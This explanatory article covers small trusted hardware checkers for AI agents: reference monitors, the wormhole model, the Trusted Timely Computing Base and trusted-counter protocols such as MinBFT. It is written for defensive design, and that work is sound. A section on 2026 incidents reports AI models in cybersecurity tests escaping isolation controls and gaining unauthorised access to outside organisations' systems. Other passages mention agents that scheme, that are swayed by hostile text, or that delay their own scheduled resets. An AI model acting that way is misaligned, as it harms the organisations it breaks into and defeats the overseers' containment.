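# Small trusted hardware components as checkers for AI agents

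## What a trusted checker is and why an AI agent might need one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in a loop. It receives a task, takes an action through a software tool or a physical device, reads the result and picks the next action. A checker is any component that observes the agent's actions or state and can block, alter or replace those actions. Examples include a few lines of code that reject oversized bank transfers and a separate circuit that cuts the power to a motor. Engineers call a checker trusted when the safety of the whole system depends on it. Much of the interest is in using very small checkers, in hardware that the agent's software cannot alter, to check large agents that nobody can fully predict.

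The argument for this arrangement is that checking an action can be much easier than producing it. Agents have begun to operate laboratory equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of a shared specification through which agents run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Working out how an arm should carry a tray of samples across a crowded bench may take a model with billions of parameters, and no engineer can trace in detail how the model arrived at a given movement. Checking that the commanded speed stays below a quarter of a metre per second only requires comparing two numbers. As long as the arm obeys the speed it receives, this check rules out a fast collision, whatever happened inside the model. It does not establish that the movement is a good one, since the arm may be carrying the wrong tray.

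*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same point formally. Its checker is a deterministic function that takes each intercepted event, along with the record of earlier events, and returns either "allow" or "deny". The paper proves that the resulting behaviour follows the rules for every sequence of actions the model might propose, without assuming anything about how the model behaves. The proof does assume that every effect passes through the checker and that the checker correctly identifies each event.

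Checking whether an agent followed a rule is not always easier than doing the task itself. Deciding whether an email serves the interests of the person who asked for it may take as much judgement as writing the email, and a few lines of code cannot provide that judgement.

### The reference monitor

The classical account of such a checker comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was concerned about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system from within. His solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be thought of as a table with a row for each user or program,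 a column for each file, device or program they might want to reach, and the permitted operations, such as reading, writing or executing, in each cell.

Anderson required that the hardware and software that carry this out be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests to cover completely. A mechanism that a program can rewrite protects nothing. Any programs that escape the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper proof and small. Smallness matters because someone has to establish that the mechanism works in all cases. Hired attackers can find flaws but cannot establish this, and if they fail to break in, the security of the system remains, in Anderson's word, "unknown".

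He applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware had a bounds register, a kind of reference monitor that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the monitor. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The system also failed the requirement of tamper resistance, since several teams had already broken into it.

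*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies this scheme to an agent as a cycle around each tool call. The agent, with its environment in state *s*, proposes a call *t*. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that the call would bring about, where Δ is a function describing the effects of tools. It then applies the policy to *s′*. If the policy blocks that state, the monitor discards it, the environment stays in *s*, and the agent receives feedback it can use to try something else. The verdict depends on Δ as well as on the policy, so a wrong prediction of what a tool does leads to a wrong verdict. Even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce a bad policy, because the reference monitor concept doesn't determine what the policy should be. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that the concept settles where the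 authority to release an action should lie but leaves open which rules should govern the release.

Most current agents have little of this built in. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked in today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They classify 11 as carrying over intact and 65 as missing, and most of the missing ones are protections. Developers often write rules into the prompt (the text that instructs the model) instead, but Li and colleagues find that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model reads the prompt along with web pages, files and tool results, so hostile text in those sources can compete with the rules. Nothing outside the model forces it to apply the rules before acting. And verifying that the rules always work would require verifying the model.

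### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a component is trusted if the system's safety depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it deserves this trust. A bridge inspector whose signature opens the bridge to traffic is trusted in this sense, competent or not. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, which usually means the checker, the hardware it runs on, the compiler that translated its code, and any program that can bypass it. Adding a component to the trusted computing base makes the system depend on it more, which if anything weakens the system, because one more thing can fail.

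This is why engineers are reluctant to use a second AI model as the sole checker. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that putting a language model inside the trusted computing base makes the guarantee probabilistic. Their example is a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred got through would be roughly 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Christodorescu and colleagues consider provable defences on such a foundation "perhaps impossible". They do not rule out models as one layer among several, and a 99% filter in front of a deterministic check may still be well worth having.

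Designers may also trust a deterministic checker on little evidence. *Kairos* (2026) describes an agent monitor that sits on the host machine and handles every event going in or out. This position ensures that the system always invokes the monitor, but the design simply assumes that the monitor is small and tamper-proof. Most designs make assumptions of this kind, and it is reasonable to do so, but a reader deciding whether to rely on the monitor has to look elsewhere for evidence that it has these two properties.

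### Kinds of hardware anchor

The main reason to use hardware is to prevent tampering. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) says that an adversary with enough privilege at a lower level of the system can bypass software defences for agents. The paper is mainly concerned with a compromised cloud operator, but an agent that has gained administrator rights is in much the same position relative to a checker that runs as an ordinary program on the same machine. A hardware anchor is a key, counter, clock, circuit or separate processor that software on the untrusted side cannot alter. Five kinds are relevant here, and they differ considerably in what they can do.

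- **Security chip.** The usual form is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds secret keys, stores a record of which software the machine started, and keeps counters that only go up. It executes a fixed set of commands and cannot inspect an agent's actions by itself.
- **Trusted execution environment.** This processor feature isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of one application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine and so have more code to trust; Forough and colleagues note that all such platforms can support attestation, a signed statement of which code is running.
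- **Separate microcontroller.** A small computer with its own processor, memory and clock can sit on the cable between the agent's machine and a motor or valve. An agent in full control of the main machine can then only send it messages, provided that the main machine has no way to rewrite its program.
- **Programmable logic.** In a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), engineers configure the circuits after manufacture, so the check can run as a circuit with no operating system beneath it. They can often calculate its response time to the clock cycle.
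- **Hard-wired limit.** A fuse, a mechanical stop or a pressure-relief valve contains no program at all. Software cannot argue with it, and it enforces one fixed rule.

Verification tends to get easier towards the end of that list, but the rules get cruder. A fuse, for example, responds only to current. An anchor helps protect against tampering but does little for the other two requirements. If the robotic arm has a second control cable, a perfectly protected microcontroller on the first will miss anything sent over the second. Moving a rule from software to hardware also doesn't correct any mistakes in it.

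Anderson thought a software monitor might be enough for a machine that only answered database queries, but that general-purpose secure systems would need to do the checks in hardware for speed. He also assumed that the hardware works properly. Engineers who build safety-critical systems cannot assume this, and they have terms for what may go wrong.

### Faults, timing and two kinds of property

A component with a crash fault stops working. A shop assistant who faints, for example, stops serving customers but doesn't give anyone the wrong change. A component with a Byzantine fault can misbehave in any way, including by deliberate deceit. A shop assistant with this fault may serve nine customers correctly and short-change the tenth, or quote two customers different prices for the same loaf. Byzantine faults are much harder to handle because a correct answer now is no evidence that later answers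 will be correct.

The cautious course is to treat the agent as Byzantine, meaning that it may behave arbitrarily, whether through honest error, manipulation by hostile text or deliberate scheming. A design that withstands arbitrary behaviour doesn't need to identify the cause. Designers hope that the checker can fail only by crashing, and that a crash leaves things safe, as when a spring closes a lift brake after the power fails. That hope needs its own support, because a programming error or a corrupted memory cell can make the checker Byzantine too, so that it approves what it should refuse.

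A synchronous system has known upper bounds on how long each computing step and each message can take, and an asynchronous system has none. When there are bounds, a missed deadline shows that something has gone wrong. Without them, a missing message may be lost or just late, and waiting longer does not settle which. A large model on shared servers is closer to asynchronous, because its reply may take one second or forty. A checker that has to stop a robot arm before it hits something needs guaranteed timing. The wormholes model meets this need by placing a small subsystem with guaranteed timing inside a larger system that lacks it.

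Rules also come in two basic kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the doors of a lift never open between floors. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment proves it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every passenger who presses the button eventually gets a lift. No finite recording can disprove this, since the lift might still come. Adding a deadline, such as "within five minutes", turns it into a safety property, but only a checker with a reliable clock can monitor it. The technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, and there are theoretical limits on which rules of either kind a checker can enforce.

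The two kinds conflict in practice. A checker that refuses every action satisfies many safety properties but makes the agent useless. *Kairos* attributes the difficulty to missing information. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where an instruction came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody wrote down in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore lean towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

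### The containment failures of 2026

AI agents have already gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published the same month, disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. OpenAI's models defeated a barrier, whereas Anthropic's met none, and both companies had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer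 of defence where it needed several. Testing the models beforehand had not given enough warning either. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had missed misalignment of this severity, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of another model that earlier evaluations had not captured. These incidents don't prove that a small hardware checker would have prevented them, since the isolation controls that OpenAI's models got past were themselves checkers in the sense used here, and OpenAI trusted them although they were not trustworthy.

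### Three questions to ask of any checker

A checker can only apply rules to the information it receives. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, which reveal almost nothing about whether it is posting a comment or deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one system that instead checks the messages between browser and website, where the same actions have a recognisable meaning. The problem is severe for a microcontroller on a motor cable, which receives speeds and positions but cannot detect what is on the tray.

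A checker's ability to stop an action depends largely on when it reaches its verdict. *Kairos* distinguishes changes to stored data, which a system can hold in a staging area and discard, from effects on outside parties, which are irreversible once they leave the system. If a checker reaches its verdict after a payment or message has gone out, it can only record it. With a moving robot arm, even a prompt refusal may not be enough, because something still has to bring the arm to a stop.

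As evidence that the checker works, Anderson asked for a proof that its design is secure and a demonstration that the machine actually built matches that design.

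## Systems with a trusted timely part and an untrusted remainder

A proof about a checker needs different timing assumptions for the checker and the agent it watches. An engineer can often guarantee that a microcontroller will finish a short routine within a millisecond, but nobody can guarantee that a large model on shared servers will reply within a second. Treating the whole system as timely would therefore be wrong about the agent, while treating it all as asynchronous would make it impossible to prove anything that depends on a deadline, such as that a robot arm will stop in time.

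Distributed computing researchers faced this difficulty long before AI agents, because services like air traffic control had to meet deadlines on unpredictable infrastructure. *Travelling through Wormholes*, by Veríssimo at the University of Lisbon, addresses it with a model that makes different assumptions about different parts of one system. The term "wormhole" comes from physics, where it means a hypothetical shortcut through space that would let a traveller reach a distant point sooner than light could by the ordinary route.

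### Payload, wormhole and gateway

The model divides a system into a payload system *P* and a wormhole subsystem *W*, each with its own processes. The payload processes run the applications and exchange messages over ordinary channels. The assumptions about the payload, *H*(*P*), are normally weak, so computing and messages may take any amount of time and faults may be Byzantine. The assumptions about the wormhole, *H*(*W*), are normally stronger. For example, they may state that computing and message delays have known bounds and that processes fail only by crashing. Payload processes can communicate with wormhole processes only through gateways with well-defined interfaces. The wormhole's guarantees hold at the gateway, and a payload process needs no information about what is behind it.

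Veríssimo's model doesn't specify what *H*(*P*) and *H*(*W*) contain, how many processes there are on each side, or what kind of interface a gateway has. He recommends a weak payload that does most of the work and a few small, simple wormholes that the payload calls only when necessary. For an AI agent, the payload would be the AI model, its tools and the operating system around them, and a checker with its own processor and clock would be a wormhole.

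A wormhole can be local, serving one machine without communicating with other wormholes, or distributed, with parts that exchange messages over their own channels. A local wormhole is enough to stop one robot arm on time. If two arms share a bench and a fault in one should stop the other, the designer needs a distributed wormhole, because the ordinary network between them may delay the stop message. A distributed wormhole takes more work to build because the designer must guarantee the timing of a network as well as a processor.

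The gateway also limits what a timing guarantee covers. If a wormhole guarantees to run a function within ten milliseconds, that period starts when the request arrives at the gateway and ends when the result is ready there. The process may take any amount of time to make the request, or to pick up the result and use it. Neves, Correia and Veríssimo note this limit in their own design in *Wormhole-Aware Byzantine Protocols*, where an answer is ready at the interface within a known period but may take arbitrarily long to reach the process that asked. An agent that asks a wormhole for permission to move an arm may therefore get a prompt answer but act on it an hour later, when someone is standing in the way.

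### What a watchdog guarantees

A watchdog is a timer that triggers some action unless a program keeps resetting it. Veríssimo points out that adding one to an otherwise untimed system makes only the trigger timely. If the watchdog starts a program in the payload, that program runs at the payload's speed, which by assumption has no lower bound. Engineers often add a watchdog and assume that they have made the response timely as well.

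Veríssimo argues that a watchdog and the low-level reboot machinery should be treated together as a wormhole, up to the point where control returns to the ordinary software. He accepts that a watchdog may be able to reset a real machine, which then reboots in a predictable time, but an asynchronous model cannot express this. Similarly, a computer's hardware clock ticks regularly, but an asynchronous operating system may take any amount of time to process the ticks, so a program that reads the system clock can rely on it only as a counter that goes up.

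This applies directly to emergency stops for agents. A watchdog that sends the agent a stop instruction guarantees only that the instruction leaves on time, whereas one that opens a relay in the motor's power supply guarantees that the power goes off on time, because the whole path from timer to relay lies outside the payload. The arm may still coast or fall after that, so the designer has to know how it behaves without power.

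### Expecting timeliness and building it

Veríssimo's central argument is a response to a 1985 theorem about consensus, the problem of getting several processes to settle on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that in an asynchronous system, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that consensus terminates if even one process may crash. A process that waits for a missing vote may wait forever if the sender has crashed, but if it proceeds without the vote and the sender was only slow, the two may decide on different values.

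The two established ways around the theorem are to let processes make random choices and to add assumptions about time. Under partial synchrony, for example, message delays may be unbounded for a while but stay within a bound after some unknown moment. Veríssimo objects that partial synchrony relies on the system becoming timely but contains nothing to make that happen. In a hybrid design, engineers build one part to be timely and can leave the rest as slow and erratic as before.

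He says timeliness varies both over time and across the parts of a system. A network gets busier or quieter, for example, and a dedicated circuit is more predictable than a web server. A uniform model has to apply the worst component's time bound to every component. If one component is an internet connection, the safe assumption is that there is no bound at all, even for the dedicated circuit.

Neves, Correia and Veríssimo, in *Solving Vector Consensus with a Wormhole*, show how a hybrid system gets round the theorem. In a system of four processes, one of which may be Byzantine, each process signs its own value and sends it to the others over the ordinary network. Once a process has three values, it combines them in a list (the "vector") and sends the list to the others. The lists may differ, because messages arrive in different orders and the Byzantine process may send different values to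 different recipients. Each process then gives the wormhole a 20-byte hash (a fingerprint) of one list. The wormhole waits for three hashes and returns the most common one, along with a record of which processes proposed it. If at least two processes proposed it, at least one of them is correct and holds the matching list, so all the processes can adopt that list. Otherwise they try again with the next list.

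No step outside the wormhole uses a timeout. The timing assumption applies only inside, where the agreement service must eventually finish, and even a partially synchronous wormhole would be enough for this task. The theorem does not apply because the system as a whole is no longer asynchronous. Neves and colleagues count four communication steps in the best case, two of them inside the wormhole. They conclude that their protocol should outperform the two earlier solutions they know of on a local network, but they base this on counts of steps and signature checks, not measured times.

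A failure detector is a component that reports which processes appear to have crashed. Chandra and Toueg showed in the 1990s that consensus becomes possible when an asynchronous system has one. Like a wormhole, a failure detector keeps the assumptions about time inside one component. But their work specifies what the detector should report without explaining how to build one in a system where delays have no bound. A wormhole gives the detector a timely place to run and can also do other jobs.

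The difference matters more when faults may be malicious, since a detector then has to recognise misbehaviour as well as silence. Neves and colleagues note that intrusion detection systems can easily raise thousands of alarms a day, most of them false. A malicious process can also hold back its messages as if the network were congested, then resume once enough of the other processes suspect it. This delays all the processes without revealing which one is malicious. Neves and colleagues' wormhole avoids this problem because it only counts hashes and does not need to identify malicious processes.

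### How far to trust an assumption

Assumption coverage is the probability that an assumption holds in the real system. Veríssimo argues that designers should judge an assumption together with its coverage. He compares the assumption that a local function finishes within a known time with the assumption that a message arrives within a known time. In an open system such as the internet, the first is much more likely to hold, because it depends on one machine, whereas the second depends on all the equipment along the message's route. A system that needs only the local bound is therefore safer than one that needs the message bound.

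A proof gives no guarantee when one of its assumptions fails, though the system may still behave well. If a proof needs both bounds, and they hold independently with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.95, the guarantee applies about 94.9% of the time.

Designers can raise coverage by limiting where an assumption has to hold. The local bound might apply only to functions on a small real-time kernel, and the message bound only to messages on a separate network with controlled traffic. Veríssimo suggests that coverage could then be high enough for designers to take both bounds for granted. This seems too strong, since real-time kernels also have bugs, and his own group added safeguards in case its wormhole missed a deadline.

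Veríssimo makes a related criticism of "hybrid fault" models, which date from the 1980s and assume that the processes in a uniform system will fail in a certain mixture of ways. A designer might assume that among ten identical servers at most one will be Byzantine and at most two will crash. This permits more efficient algorithms than assuming that all three are Byzantine. However, nothing in how the servers are built limits the faults to that mixture, so the design again relies on a property that nobody has built in. He thinks the algorithms are useful and that a hybrid architecture could justify their assumptions, because some of its components would be built so that they can only crash.

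### The Timely Computing Base

In *The Timely Computing Base*, Veríssimo, Casimiro and Fetzer describe a wormhole for timing, made up of a small module on each machine and a control channel connecting the modules. They assume known upper bounds on the modules' processing delays, their clock drift and the delivery time of messages between them. A module can fail only by crashing, which also brings down its machine. They allow the payload to be late, lose messages or crash, but assume that it never produces a wrong value.

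The first of its three services, timely execution, runs a function before a deadline or only after a set delay. An engineer must work out the function's longest possible running time in advance. The function must also be inside the module, because the ordinary operating system might otherwise move the function's code out of memory when the module needs it.

An untimed application can use this service safely by first reading a timestamp from the module and then asking the module to finish a function within, say, 50 milliseconds of that timestamp. The module either finishes the function on time or returns an error without running it. If the application stalls for a minute between the two steps, for example, the deadline will already have passed and the module will return an error.

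The second service measures durations. If an interval lasts *L*, the clock drifts by at most a fraction *ρ*, and the measurement method adds a fixed error of up to *m*, the measured value lies between *L*(1 − *ρ*) − *m* and *L*(1 + *ρ*) + *m*. With a drift of one part in ten thousand and a fixed error of one millisecond, a one-minute measurement would be off by at most seven milliseconds. An application can also get an upper limit on how long one of its own steps took by requesting one timestamp before the step and another after it. Delays in making the requests can only lengthen the measured interval, so apart from clock error, the step took no longer than the measured time.

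The third service detects timing failures, which are missed deadlines, within a fixed time. It never reports an action as late if the action finished at least a fixed margin before its deadline. An application can register a handler, a short function that the module runs as soon as it detects a failure.

Veríssimo and colleagues illustrate this with a heating system. A controller receives temperature readings, works out a setting for the burner and sends it on. Each new reading must arrive by a deadline, and the burner must acknowledge each command by another. The controller registers both deadlines with the trusted module, which turns the heating off if either is missed. The module has its own path to the power switch, so it can do this even if the controller has frozen.

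The controller's own software must still meet the third requirement, that the temperature stay close to its target. A controller that sends far too high a setting on time will pass both timing checks, so the design depends on the assumption that the payload never produces wrong values. That assumption would be unreasonable for an AI agent. The Timely Computing Base could catch an agent that goes silent, but a designer would have to add a temperature check to catch one that sends its settings on time and overheats the building.

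The module also checks its own timing. When it starts a critical computation, it sets an alarm for the deadline, and if the alarm goes off before the computation finishes, the whole machine halts. This turns an unexpected delay into a crash, which the design already handles. A machine that receives a late message also halts, but only when the message arrives. If machines halted whenever a message missed its deadline, an ordinary crash of the sender could halt all of them. A single message that reaches every machine late would still halt the whole system. Veríssimo and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, which is reasonable for a heating system but would not be for an aircraft.

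### The trusted variant

The Timely Computing Base allows only for accidental faults. In *The Design of a COTS Real-Time Distributed Security Kernel (Extended Version)*, Correia, Veríssimo and Neves (2001) extended it to malicious faults and called the result the Trusted Timely Computing Base (TTCB). The TTCB provides the three timing services in a form meant to withstand attack, along with timestamps that agree across machines. It also supplies random numbers, lets a program authenticate its local module, and runs an agreement service for 160-bit blocks.

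Authentication is necessary because a program normally reaches the module through the operating system, which an attacker may control. The program and the module set up a shared key, which lets the program detect altered or replayed replies. An attacker can still delete replies, so a safety function that depends on the payload receiving an answer can fail even though the module works correctly.

Correia and colleagues derive a time limit for the agreement service. In the version that doesn't allow for crashes, the limit is the sum of six terms: the interval between sends, the running time of the send routine, the longest message delay, the interval between reads, the running time of the receive routine, and the largest disagreement between clocks. Both intervals are included because a proposal may just miss one send and wait for the next, then just miss a read after crossing the network.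 With invented but plausible values of 10, 1, 2, 10, 1 and 1 milliseconds, the limit is 25 milliseconds. A version that still works when modules crash in the middle of a broadcast takes roughly two such cycles, or 59 milliseconds with the same values.

The TTCB used ordinary PCs running RT-Linux, in which a small real-time kernel controls the hardware and runs the usual Linux system as its lowest-priority task. A second network card connected each PC to a separate switched Ethernet, which served as the control channel. The design assumes that an attacker may take over the superuser account, which normally has complete power over a Linux machine, so a startup script removes the superuser's ability to load code into the kernel or write directly to kernel memory until the next reboot. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot reboot the machine with other settings or get physical access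 to the control network.

An agent that has gained administrator rights would be in the position of this attacker, so the TTCB was an early attempt at a checker that survives a compromised host. It was a working prototype, but only software separated the trusted part from the payload, and both ran on the same processor. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that RT-Linux can be as insecure as Linux and say dedicated tamper-proof hardware would give higher coverage. They had not finished verifying the design when they published it.

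*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) restates the rules behind such designs as five principles. Interposition requires the trusted component to control every resource that its guarantees depend on, so that nothing can bypass it. For the TTCB, these resources include the clock, the processor's scheduler and the control network. Shielding requires that no outside fault or attack can affect the component, including one that comes through its interface. Validation requires evidence that the component deserves the trust placed in it. The designer must also state exactly which properties the payload can rely on. Finally, the payload may reach the component only through one well-defined interface, where those properties hold whatever happens on the untrusted side.

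Shielding and validation correspond closely to Anderson's demands that a reference monitor be tamper proof and small enough to analyse. Interposition is narrower than his demand that the monitor always be invoked, because it protects only the resources the wormhole itself needs, while Anderson's rule covers every action of the untrusted program. Correia and colleagues state that the TTCB does not stand between programs and all their resources, and that programs call it only at crucial steps. A wormhole therefore becomes a checker in the full sense only if the designer also puts the motor or the payment system behind it, so that the agent cannot act without going through the wormhole. Others have since applied the model to vehicle architectures and written machine-checked proofs of hybrid protocols.

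### Proactive recovery and an unstated assumption

Some services run as several copies, called replicas, on different machines, so that they can survive up to *f* compromised replicas. Given enough time, an attacker may compromise more than *f*. Proactive recovery is meant to prevent this by periodically restarting each replica from a clean state, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so that the attacker has to start over after every round of restarts.

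Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, found a flaw in how designers had combined this idea with asynchronous systems. They call a system exhaustion-safe if every possible run ends before the system uses up a resource it depends on. For a replicated service, that resource is correct replicas, and it runs out when *f* + 1 replicas have failed. An asynchronous system has no limit on how long a run can last, so if the replicas can hold out against attack for only a limited time, some possible run will last longer than that, and the system is not exhaustion-safe.

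Restarts can keep postponing exhaustion only if they happen often enough. An asynchronous system cannot guarantee this, because a restart may take arbitrarily long to begin or to finish. Designers had written that recovery would run "periodically", which assumed a timing guarantee that their model ruled out.

Sousa and colleagues applied the argument to CODEX, a service that splits a private key into shares and stores them on different servers. Their attack involves two adversaries. The first moves through *f* + 1 servers, slows down their clocks and then temporarily cuts their links to the rest of the system. The second visits the same servers one at a time and copies a key share from each. Because the clocks are slow, no recovery takes place between visits, and the second adversary collects *f* + 1 shares, which are enough to reconstruct the key. An asynchronous model already permits slow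 clocks and broken links, so the first adversary only causes delays that could have occurred by accident.

Bessani and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an extension of PBFT, Castro and Liskov's Byzantine replication protocol. The extension relied on a trusted, timely counter in each replica to start that replica's recovery, but its designers had not built the architecture such a counter needs.

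Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, propose to put recovery in a wormhole, a secure and timely subsystem that starts and completes every restart on schedule, while the service itself can stay asynchronous. They built a proof-of-concept system for sharing secrets and report that it withstood several attack scenarios. The guarantee still depends on how fast an attacker can work. If recovery takes place every hour and someone finds a way to compromise *f* + 1 replicas in ten minutes, restarting on schedule will not help, and it is very hard to estimate how likely an assumption about future attackers is to hold. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, later added a way for correct replicas to trigger the recovery of replicas they suspect.

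Operators could easily make the same mistake with agents. An operator might restart an agent's environment from a clean image every hour to remove anything a hostile web page has planted there. If the schedule runs on a machine where the agent has administrator rights, the agent can delay the restart, and whatever was planted can last longer than an hour.

### Drawing the line by message size

A more recent design, AlterBFT, distinguishes between small and large messages instead of between components. *Message Size Matters* (Milošević, Cason and colleagues, 2025) presents it for blockchains and similar services in public clouds. AlterBFT assumes that small messages between honest replicas always arrive within a known time, and that large messages may be late for an unknown period but eventually become timely too.

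A permanent time limit reduces the number of replicas needed. Synchronous protocols can tolerate *f* Byzantine replicas out of 2*f* + 1, while partially synchronous ones need 3*f* + 1. With 100 replicas, a synchronous protocol can therefore tolerate 49 malicious ones instead of 33. But if messages exceed the limit, two honest replicas may reach conflicting decisions. The limit therefore has to be generous, which makes the protocol slow.

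Milošević and colleagues measured delays over three months and found that messages of up to 4 kilobytes arrived much faster than larger ones, and with much less variation in delay. The table gives delays in milliseconds for messages of 2 and 128 kilobytes. The first two columns of figures show the 99.99th percentile, the delay that only one message in ten thousand exceeded.

| Setting | 2 KB, 99.99% | 128 KB, 99.99% | 2 KB, longest | 128 KB, longest |
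|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Amazon region, small machines | 5.13 | 120.48 | 10.87 | 180.10 |
| One Amazon region, large machines | 1.01 | 3.99 | 6.64 | 107.34 |
| Five Amazon regions | 197.50 | 1,399.00 | 2,008.50 | 7,295.50 |
| Five DigitalOcean regions | 383.00 | 4,953.50 | 591.50 | 5,879.00 |
| Between the two providers | 1,114.00 | 5,976.00 | 4,625.50 | 6,558.00 |

They cannot fully explain the gap. Networks split large messages into packets, and a message is complete only when its slowest packet arrives. A simulation of this effect alone gave 8.13 milliseconds for the larger message in the first setting, far below the 120.48 milliseconds they measured.

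AlterBFT uses small messages for everything that safety depends on. The replica that leads a round sends its block of transactions in a large message and, separately, a small signed vote that contains only the block's hash. If it proposes two different blocks, its two signed votes prove this, so the other replicas don't have to wait for the blocks. A replica that has enough votes for a block passes on proof of those votes, then waits for twice the small-message time limit. This gives the proof time to reach every honest replica and any contrary evidence time to come back. In tests across five Amazon regions, the delay before a decision was 1.5 to 14.9 times shorter than with earlier synchronous protocols.

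In Veríssimo's terms, AlterBFT still expects timeliness. Small messages travel over the same cloud networks as large ones, with no separate channel to keep them on time. The evidence for the limit on their delay is statistical, and the longest delay for a small message between Amazon regions was about ten times the 99.99th percentile. Milošević and colleagues reply that replicas receive the same information by several routes, so safety fails only if many messages are late and malicious replicas collude. They also assume that an attacker cannot interfere with communication between honest replicas, but an attacker might do so by flooding the network.

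That may be an acceptable risk for a ledger. A separate control channel like that of the TTCB is better justified for a distributed checker that has to stop machinery, although such a channel is hard to arrange across five continents and easy to install only within one building. A trusted counter in each replica can also reduce the number of replicas needed to 2*f* + 1, without making agreement depend on how quickly messages arrive.

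## Trusted counters and voting among agents

A trusted counter holds a signing key and a number that only goes up, and it signs each message together with the next number without checking whether the message is true. This helps prevent equivocation, which means making conflicting statements to different parties about the same matter. For example, a faulty server might tell one bank branch that an account is empty and another that it holds a thousand euros, and neither branch would notice anything wrong on its own. Much of the overhead of Byzantine protocols comes from guarding against equivocation, so a trusted counter in each replica makes them considerably more efficient.

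### Why quorums have to overlap

Suppose *n* replicas keep copies of a ledger, and up to *f* of them may be Byzantine. Before a replica acts on a new entry, it collects votes from a quorum, a set of replicas large enough to decide. A quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members, because the *f* faulty replicas may never vote, and no replica can tell a vote that will never come from one delayed by a slow network. Any two quorums of this size share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members.

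The protocol must prevent two quorums from approving different versions of the same entry. A correct replica votes only once per entry, so one correct replica in their overlap is enough. Up to *f* members of the overlap may be faulty, so it must contain at least *f* + 1 replicas. This gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With exactly 3*f* + 1 replicas, each quorum has 2*f* + 1 members and any two share at least *f* + 1.

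With 2*f* + 1 replicas, a quorum has only *f* + 1 members, and two quorums may share only one replica, which may be faulty. For example, when *f* = 1 there are three replicas, A, B and C. Suppose the leader, A, is faulty. For the next ledger entry, A sends B a payment to Smith and sends C a payment to Jones. A and B form a quorum for Smith, and A and C form a quorum for Jones, so B and C record different payments. Adding a fourth replica, D, prevents this because quorums then need three votes. A would need votes from two of the other three replicas for each payment, so at least one correct replica would have to vote for both.

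With three replicas, a trusted counter prevents A from getting B and C to accept different versions of the same entry. Two quorums then need to share only one member, even if that member is faulty. The condition becomes *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, which is also what ordinary protocols need to survive crashes alone. To tolerate two Byzantine replicas, an operator then needs five machines instead of seven. The operator also needs fewer versions of the software, since the replicas should run different software so that one bug doesn't bring them all down.

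### A request in MinBFT

MinBFT, a protocol from 2013, does this with a component called the Unique Sequential Identifier Generator (USIG), which contains little more than a counter and a key. A request passes through the following steps.

1. The leader receives a client's request and gives its USIG a proposal to execute that request next.
2. The USIG adds one to its counter, signs the proposal together with the new value, and returns the signature as a certificate.
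3. The leader sends the proposal and certificate to the other replicas. Each of them checks the signature, and also checks that the value follows directly on the last one it received from this leader.
4. Each replica that accepts the proposal has its own USIG sign a commit message, which it sends to the others.
5. A replica that holds *f* + 1 matching commitments executes the request and replies to the client. The client accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be correct.

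PBFT, the standard protocol without trusted components, needs three phases where MinBFT needs two. In the extra phase, the replicas compare what the leader told each of them.

### Detecting equivocation and preventing it

The USIG will sign anything, including two contradictory proposals. Followers prevent this from causing conflicting decisions by accepting no gaps in the leader's counter values. Bessani and colleagues give the example of a leader that obtains certificates for two conflicting statements, *x* with the value 47 and *y* with the value 55. A follower that never receives *x* stops at 46 and processes nothing more from this leader. A follower that receives *x* but not *y* stops at 54. One that receives both also stops at 54, and now has proof that the leader is faulty. One follower therefore never accepts *x* while another accepts *y*. MinBFT detects equivocation after the leader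 has attempted it, and each follower has to obtain and check everything the leader has signed.

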